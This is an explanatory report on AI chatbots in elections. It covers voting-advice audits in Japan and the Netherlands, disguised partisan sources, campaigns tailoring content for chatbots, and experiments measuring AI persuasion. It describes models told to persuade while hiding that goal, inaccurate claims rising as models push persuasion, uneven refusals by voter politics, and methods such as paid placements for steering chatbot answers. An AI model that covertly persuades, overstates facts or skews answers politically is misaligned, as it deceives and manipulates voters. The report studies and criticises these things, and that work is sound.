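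A comparison between the models also counts against the explanation. If missing newspapers were why models favoured the Communists, the models that cited newspapers most should have favoured them least. But Grok, which drew mainly on newspapers, had a larger average effect (about 60 points) than GPT-5 Mini, which drew mainly on party websites (53 points). Two model families are too few to settle the matter.

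Citations are ambiguous evidence of what caused a recommendation. A model might select the Communist Party first and then add links to the party's website to justify the choice.

To find out whether models mistake party material for journalism, Miyazaki and Hall had four of them label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each. The models recognised the major newspapers and broadcasters almost every time. Their labels for party pages varied widely, and in some conditions a party page was nearly always labelled as news. *Akahata* is hard to classify because it has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news reports, and Miyazaki and Hall concede that calling it news is not straightforwardly wrong. The exercise also doesn't establish that models give *Akahata* more weight in their advice when they label it as news. The obvious test would be to remove the party's site from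 the search results and see whether the recommendations change.

The runs without web search come closest to such a test, because a model without search cannot read today's *Akahata* or be blocked by a newspaper's website.

| Model | Effect with search | Effect without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

These figures, again in percentage points, hardly differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 96 of its 100 prompts when it could not search. Among the cheaper models, the effect persisted in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast but weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Search seems to matter for some models, but it cannot be the main explanation for the others. In their supplement, Miyazaki and Hall call the pattern "a structural feature of these models", which is hard to reconcile with their abstract's confident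 account of blocked newspapers.

*Akahata* could still have influenced the models during training, if open websites supply a large share of the text they learn from. But decades of ordinary reporting on the Communists' defence of Article 9 could have taught the models the same association, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a university summary of the study, mentions none of these difficulties and presents the choice of sources as the established cause.

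### The same funnel in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority had found a similar pattern a few months earlier, in a country where no party newspaper could easily explain it. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). It compared their answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established questionnaires that match voters' views to parties' positions.

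Because every party had the same number of profiles, good advice would have named the parties about equally often. Two parties accounted for over 56% of the first choices, and for more than 80% with one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the shares at 30% for Geert Wilders's far-right PVV and 25% for the alliance of GroenLinks and Labour. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats or the Farmer–Citizen Movement, even to voters whose views matched those parties exactly.

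Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick whichever party seems a safe choice for a voter's side of the spectrum, and may not distinguish well between parties with similar views. His guess is reasonable, since the two favoured parties were also leading the polls, but it doesn't explain every result. The chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little press coverage, surprisingly often, and Japan's Communists are not front-runners.

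In both the Dutch and Japanese tests, one party received many of the recommendations on its side of the political spectrum. This looks like a general weakness of language models that have to name a single party. The open newspaper may help explain why the Communists benefited in Japan, but probably not why a single party benefited so much.

The Dutch authority wants chatbot companies to stop their systems from giving voting advice, and Brazil has banned chatbots from recommending candidates. But refusals can also vary with a voter's politics. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini declined to answer 21% of right-leaning profiles and 16% of left-leaning ones, and 38% of those for voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. If chatbots follow a ban only some of the time, some voters could still get advice while others don't.

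Hall, who discloses that he advises Meta and other technology companies, thinks that refusal falls short of what voters need. He would have chatbots take the voter's values as given but check candidates' promises against their records, using machine-readable party positions published by an independent body. The German service Wahl.Chat already does something narrower by answering from party manifestos and telling users when a manifesto does not cover their question. Its founder, Michel Schimpf, admits that a determined user can still push it toward a biased answer. After an AI voting aid for the Dutch municipal elections reportedly recommended parties that were not running, a Dutch minister considered such tools unreliable even under very strict instructions, according to an answer published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

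### Disguised sources and plain errors

American chatbots often decline to pick a candidate and compare the candidates instead, as ChatGPT did for Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter in the NPR story. The quality of the comparison depends on its sources. During the 2026 midterm campaign, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked chatbots' answers for citations of partisan sites made to look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

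In Alaska, which had a close Senate race, the names of two sites did not reveal their political ties. The Alaska Independent belongs to a left-leaning publisher, American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, a real local paper with no connection to The Alaska Independent, reported who owned them. *Akahata*'s web address, by contrast, contains the Communist Party's initials. In 7.7% of the American answers, a disguised site was the only source named in the text itself.

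The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, a difference of ten answers out of the 24 each chatbot gave. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had been publishing much more often, so this gap may not reflect a preference in the models. The prompts also centred on twelve of these sites, so a voter asking an ordinary question might see them less often.

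NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the audit's findings because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its analysts wrote up the audit themselves for Politico, which did not repeat the tests. This doesn't discredit the finding about labels, since anyone can check whether an answer mentions a site's owner. The headline figure calls for more caution because it depends largely on the choice of sites and prompts.

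Some answers are wrong regardless of their sources. The think-tank Demos tested chatbots before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026 and found that more than a third of the answers were inaccurate, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Several chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals, and some listed an incumbent who was not standing. In Japan, Komine and Hamada report that a reporter for the Yomiuri newspaper asked Gemini which candidates in a Tokyo constituency were keen to support people raising children. Two of the four people it named were not candidates, and a second attempt also produced errors. When asked about an opposition candidate's record, Grok found no specific achievements, although the candidate had submitted a bill.

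Mistakes like these are accidental, but AI tools can also repeat deliberate falsehoods. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Voters who distrusted the anonymous video might well have used one of those tools to check it.

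### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Candidates have noticed that they may be able to change chatbots' answers. Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that a chatbot recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. He published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and when the chatbot was asked again, it favoured him, The Straits Times reports. This single before-and-after comparison can't establish that the new page made the difference, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. A reliable test would need many repetitions, ideally with an unchanged rival site for comparison.

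It plausibly did, because chatbots search the web for current facts, and a state legislative primary generates few of them. Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots for political clients, found that text added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later. Lloyd had taken advice from CampSight, a tool built by the progressive group Run for Something. Its technology chief, Jordan Haines, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots report about them. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University and has no such tool to promote, thinks the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control what they say. Haines is probably closer to the truth about obscure candidates and Noveck about famous ones, because a single web page about a famous candidate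 competes with thousands of others.

Money could narrow that difference. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report, describes a pitch by the consulting firm Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and material on Reddit and YouTube. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected his platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the report does not establish that he bought the plan. Firms in this new business charge from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

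A candidate who explains his policies clearly on his own website is doing nothing wrong. Paid placements are more troubling because a chatbot may present them as independent support. A voter might read that "several sources describe him as strong on housing" without being told that the campaign paid for those sources. This is manipulation if the term is defined as hidden influence, even if the chatbot has no motive of its own.

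Hall's worry about publishers who block crawlers has a parallel in the United States. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual sites. Being easy to read does not guarantee a citation, as Grok's reliance on Japanese newspapers shows, but it takes little effort and is very unlikely to hurt a site's chances.

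### From answers to votes

None of these audits shows how many votes changed, because none of them involved voters. Estimating this would require knowing how many people ask for a recommendation, how often it differs from what they would have chosen anyway, and how often they follow it. Even the first number is uncertain. About one American adult in thirty wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to choose, according to Pew's figures. Cameron Hickey, head of the National Conference on Citizenship, told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote.

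Suppose that 33 voters in every 1,000 ask for a recommendation and that 11 of them receive one that differs from their own choice. If one in ten of those 11 follows it, about one vote in 1,000 changes. If half of them do, between five and six votes change. That could matter in a very close race if the changes favoured one side. The audits provide some evidence about how often recommendations differ from voters' own choices, but none about how often voters follow them.

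Election results cannot show whether the chatbots' advice changed votes. The Communists held 0.9% of seats after the Japanese election, which rules out a large surge, but they might have done slightly worse without the chatbots. People who ask for advice also may not follow it. One Tokyo office worker told the Yomiuri that he called ChatGPT his "buddy" and had consulted it about the election. He suspected that it sometimes told him what he wanted to hear, so he instructed it to answer as a neutral third party, and then went to hear the party leaders speak in the street before deciding.

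## The British experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive

Audits of voting advice record which party a chatbot names, but they don't measure whether talking to it changes anyone's mind. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three unusually large experiments that tested this. The team, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran them between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Nineteen language models argued about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of the 466,769 factual claims the models made.

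The experiments tested how a chatbot's size, knowledge of the user, instructions and training affect how persuasive it is.

### What one participant did

A participant, say a nurse in Leeds, signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She first writes a few sentences about what she would change in the world, which screens out people who aren't paying attention. She learns from a consent form that she may talk to an AI. After questions about her age, education and politics, the survey randomly assigns her a policy, such as cutting Britain's net carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. She answers three questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100 and explains her view in writing. The researchers average the three answers into one opinion score.

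The survey then randomly picks a model, a persuasion strategy and whether the model sees her earlier answers. The model is instructed to win her support for the policy, or to strengthen it if she already agrees, without telling her that this is the goal. She can stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards she answers the same three questions, explains any change and rates the conversation. She then learns on a final page that an AI wrote the messages and was trying to persuade her.

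A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, such as dogs or office work. Hackenburg and colleagues report the effects in percentage points, which are points on the opinion scale.

These experiments test overt persuasion. The AI openly argues for a position on the topic under discussion, but it conceals that its assigned goal is to persuade. The results apply only to people who have such a conversation.

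### Model size and personal data

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave ten freely downloadable models the same basic training in conversation. The smallest, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, moved opinions by 1.2 points, and the largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, moved them by 8.7. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.8 points.

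Size mattered much less among commercial models. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both thought to be much larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by only 8.6. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ in their post-training, the further training that changes how a finished model behaves. The gap between them is about what the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The comparison shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but OpenAI has not explained what it changed, so it is unclear which part of the post-training made the difference.

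In the British experiments, personalising the models' arguments added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalisation added as much as one point. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and in later rounds also her age, party, education and other details. The fear that machines will tailor arguments to each voter goes back at least to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy accused of microtargeting voters in 2016.

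Earlier studies of whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive had produced mixed results. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that advertisements matched to a reader's personality worked better, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain in two experiments with 3,681 Americans, but the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more. The British sample was large enough to show that the gain is small rather than zero. That result applies to a chatbot that is talking to someone for the first time and has a short profile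 of her. An assistant that remembers months of private conversations has much more information about the person, and none of these experiments tested one.

### How a reward model picks the reply

The researchers also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made almost no difference. The other used a reward model, a separate AI model that scores possible replies.

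The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. It learned to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would be from partial versions cut off at various points. Suppose a participant says that she would like to support net zero but can't afford higher heating bills. The persuading model drafts twelve replies, which might include an expression of sympathy, figures on insulation, or a question about her current bills. The reward model predicts how persuasive the conversation will be if each reply is sent. She sees only the reply with the highest score, and the process repeats at every turn.

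Choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This increase, given as 51% in the study's headline, made the small model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The much larger Llama 405B rose from 7.6 to 9.8. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much.

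Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model that guided the small Llama model was a customised GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A propagandist with limited resources would need substitutes for both GPT-4o and those conversations.

### Instructions and the number of facts

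In most conversations, the model received one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from research on campaigning, such as deep canvassing (listening at length before arguing), moral reframing (tying the policy to the person's own values) and appeals to norms (showing that other people agree). The information instruction was to present new facts, studies and expert opinion.

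The information instruction worked best. Across the experiments it moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than using no technique. Human campaigners have used deep canvassing successfully on doorsteps, but the researchers caution that it may be at a disadvantage here because people find an AI less empathetic.

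To explain these results, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims an AI made in a conversation, a measure they call information density. "The school roof leaks in four places" would count as a claim, while "every child deserves a dry classroom" would not. GPT-4o did the counting, and its counts closely tracked those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. These results are from the third experiment.

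| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic instruction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Free choice of techniques | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Across the instructions tested in all three experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all models, instructions and training methods, the density of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion, and for 75% among the commercial models.

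### Do more facts cause more persuasion?

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the information instruction must have caused these models to persuade better. They did not randomize the number of claims, though, and the same instruction also told models to use analogies, correct misconceptions and break complicated points into simple ones. Any of these could have contributed to the improvement.

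Several results don't fit the density explanation well. Models told to appeal to norms made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction, yet were slightly less persuasive. Facts about how many people support a policy may persuade less than facts about the policy itself. With the information instruction, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5.

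The number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's effect on persuasion. In the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each should have added about 0.35 points of persuasion. The actual gain was 2.3 points.

The researchers repeated their analysis using participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" and found the same pattern. This helps rule out a quirk in how GPT-4o counts claims as the explanation. It is weaker evidence about cause, since people may say they learned something because they have just changed their minds.

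Newer models provide the best evidence against a general rule. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two American experiments, using both the British information instruction and a plain one. They measured the percentage of people who supported a policy, so their figures are not directly comparable to points on an opinion scale. These are the results for the four models in the second experiment, from November 2025.

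| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

*Shift in support in the direction the chatbot argued, in percentage points.*

The information instruction had no overall advantage. It nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect, and it had also made the older GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the first experiment, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues then had another model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association with persuasion, but a chatbot may suggest action because the person has already been persuaded.

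Other evidence suggests that facts help chatbots persuade. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports election experiments in which chatbots became less persuasive when their instructions banned facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make the whole conversation worse, which would reduce persuasion for a different reason. Facts probably explain part of the effect, but these experiments don't show that adding more of them is enough to increase persuasion. A better test would keep the argument the same and randomly vary how many facts support it.

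### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. Its scores agreed well with the fact-checkers' on the sample. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share fell when models received the information instruction. The table shows this drop for the third experiment, along with how strongly participants agreed that they had learned a lot.

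| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, information instruction | "Learned a lot", other instructions | "Learned a lot", information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% | 66 | 72 |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% | 67 | 79 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% | 71 | 80 |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% | 66 | 75 |

Participants felt they had learned more from the less accurate conversations, which contained more true statements as well as more false ones. By a rough calculation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation with the other instructions, and about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims with the information instruction.

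Other methods of increasing persuasion also reduced accuracy. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. The AI made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

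The news report *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes chatbots overwhelming people with facts, some of them fabricated. To test whether the fabrications helped persuade people, the researchers told one model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, they found no evidence that false claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model pressed for twenty facts runs out of facts it can state reliably.

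Persuasion and accuracy may be compatible. Among the models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations also raised accuracy by 5 percentage points without making them less persuasive. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to today's models. But someone who trains a model only to change minds still has no incentive to check whether it has become less truthful.

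### Conversation, messages and the month after

A conversation persuaded people more than a written message did, at least at first. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and talking to the model moved them by about 3 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. The conversations lasted longer and usually contained more text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of more argument.

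Argyle and colleagues found no such benefit. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration or on teachers expressing political opinions in class. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change. All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others, although the researchers had predicted that the conversations would work best.

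The experiment by Argyle and colleagues was large enough to detect a difference like the British one, so sample size doesn't explain the disagreement. The results may differ because Argyle and colleagues kept the content of the arguments similar across the four approaches. If conversation helps mainly by letting the AI introduce more material, it would have made little difference in that design. The model was also older, and the two studies covered different countries and issues.

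In Britain, conversation's advantage over a written message had almost disappeared a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute chat. But comparing the two also requires the follow-up results for the written message, which are in their supplement.

| | Immediately afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|
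| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 |

*Effect in points on the 100-point scale.*

The follow-up estimates are uncertain, so a real difference of a point or two between conversations and short texts could remain. Still, they suggest that a campaign would gain most from conversations held shortly before people vote, and that a short text might work almost as well as a conversation weeks earlier.

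### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Most of the issues in the British experiments were policies that people may have heard few arguments about. Voters usually know more about presidential candidates, and Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also change voters' views of candidates. They ran experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Each participant exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that supported one side.

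*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American presidential experiment of more than 2,000 people, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. This is less than half the effect of a typical British conversation, as one would expect if new information persuades and most voters already know a lot about the candidates. The chatbots also moved voters in Canada and Poland. Roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month, similar to the British result.

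Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as a Nature Asia press release points out. Their opinions moved anyway, so telling people about the attempt does not fully protect them. It may protect them partly, but testing that would require a comparison group that was not told.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. A 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the advertisement. This second comparison is weaker because participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, owing to a technical fault. The researchers instead used an estimate from an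 earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples.

These results compare one conversation with one viewing. The typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot, far more than fits in a one-minute advertisement. But advertisements reach people who would never choose to discuss college fees with a chatbot. A champion debater or professional canvasser would also be harder for a chatbot to outperform than a short video.

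### When an explanation persuades

All of these chatbots had instructions to persuade, unlike an assistant asked to explain a policy. But the most successful British instruction was much like advice on writing a good explanation: lead with the best evidence, cite studies, simplify complex points and correct misconceptions. A persuader follows the same advice but uses only the evidence for one side.

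This makes it hard to recognise one-sided answers, such as the overview of the school-roof bond that left out the district's reserves. Users also can't rely on their sense of having learned something, because in the British experiments that sense rose while accuracy fell.

Even an accurate and balanced answer will change some people's minds, so a change of opinion is a poor test of an assistant. A fairer test would be to ask the assistant for the case on each side, then check whether both answers are equally accurate and include the strongest available evidence.

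In the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents in all three countries, according to Nature Asia, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suspect that the models have more information about some positions than others. An assistant with such gaps could explain one side's positions less well even if no one had told it to take sides.

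## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. This was a much harder test than the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which chatbots were more persuasive than campaign videos, because a video can't answer a voter's objections. The team, which includes many of the researchers from the British experiments, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They registered their plans before collecting the data.

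They published the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November under a narrower title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The revision adds a follow-up survey, higher donation figures for the AI, and a caution that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

The first three experiments worked much like the earlier British ones, except that a website paired each participant with either an AI or a human persuader who was online, and participants were not told which. In a typed conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, the two discussed one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the information instruction that had worked best in the earlier experiments.

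### The human opponents

The least skilled opponents were 132 ordinary workers from Prolific. To find better ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 workers competed to persuade 2,634 other people. They invited roughly the top tenth of the competitors to the first experiment, and 87 took part.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The 19 canvassers, who took part in the third experiment, worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In each skilled group, the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus based on how they did relative to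 the AI, which averaged about £8 per conversation.

| Opponents | Number | Pay per hour | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

*Effects in points on the 100-point opinion scale, from the June version.*

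AI was more persuasive than every human group, and no individual did better than AI either. The most persuasive debater moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, while AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. Although the canvassers had by far the most practice, they did no better than the tournament winners, presumably because they are used to talking rather than typing.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started with relatively low support for the policy (8.7 points) than among those with high initial support (3.7 points), who had less room to move. Accuracy varied widely between models, with some making more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others making far less accurate ones.

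### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for a rematch after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them their old conversations, how far each one had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Until then, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

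After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, an improvement that could be due to chance. AI's lead fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1. (The table gives 4.6 for the uncoached debaters because it averages AI's performance over three experiments.)

The researchers also tested the AI with limits on its speed and reply length. In the first experiment, a debater had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words and started almost instantly. In the second, some participants therefore talked to an AI limited to about 51 words per reply, which waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. This restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

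Because participants were randomly assigned to the restricted AI, this is good evidence that AI's lead depends on writing more, faster. Why that helps is less clear, but Hackenburg and colleagues point to information density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. The drop was only half as large for how enjoyable the conversation was and how well understood they felt.

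The debaters' own numbers fit this explanation poorly. If 1.6 extra claims are a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice that many and still only tied with them. Perhaps the debaters persuaded people more with each claim, or perhaps long replies help in some other way, such as by answering several objections at once. The handicap also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Testing one AI that sends short replies quickly and another that sends long replies slowly would help separate the two effects.

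### What typing does to the contest

If AI wins by saying more, the restriction to text matters a lot. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say well over 200 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. A spoken debate would also slow the AI down, because people can't listen as fast as they can read. The website also made things harder for the humans by preventing them from pasting in prepared answers or starting to type before the other person had replied.

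Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video persuaded people only slightly better than text, and attentive listening in video conversations did not add to the persuasive effect. These findings give reason to doubt that human warmth would close the gap, but they don't address how much each side can say. Typed conversation is the right test for a chatbot on a campaign website or in a messaging app, but the experiments are a much poorer guide to what would happen on a doorstep or in a courtroom.

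### Raising real money

The fourth experiment tested the canvassers on a cause they knew well, the charity Save the Children, for which their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

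According to the June version, AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, so AI was nearly three times as effective. In the November version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, which makes AI more than three times as effective. These ratios could be much larger or smaller, because the canvassers' effect in the June analysis could have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. The difference between AI and the canvassers was clearer, at 10.8 pence with a range of 6.4 to 15.1.

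The firm's past donors had given an average of £36.50 each, presumably of their own money. The participants were deciding what to do with a pound they had just been given, and it is much easier to persuade someone to give away a small windfall.

The changes in opinion shrank substantially over time, whether an AI or a human had produced them. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back for a survey they had not planned in advance, a median of 10 months after the conversations in the first two experiments and 5 months after those in the third. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and their conversations four or five months earlier had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

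### From opinions to signatures

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions, a more political act than giving to a children's charity. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI about a campaign, such as one to adopt proportional representation, oppose facial recognition or improve the treatment of pigs. Those who wanted to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive the campaign's emails.

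Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The methods that worked best for getting signatures differed from those that worked best for changing minds. In the second experiment, the information instruction was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, though it still added 16.2 percentage points. A free mix of all the techniques added 23.7 points, and helping people plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2. In the school-roof vote, an AI using the planning technique might ask a supporter of the bond which day she will vote and how she will get there.

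The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A study that measured only opinions would miss this effect on supporters, which could matter a lot in an election with low turnout.

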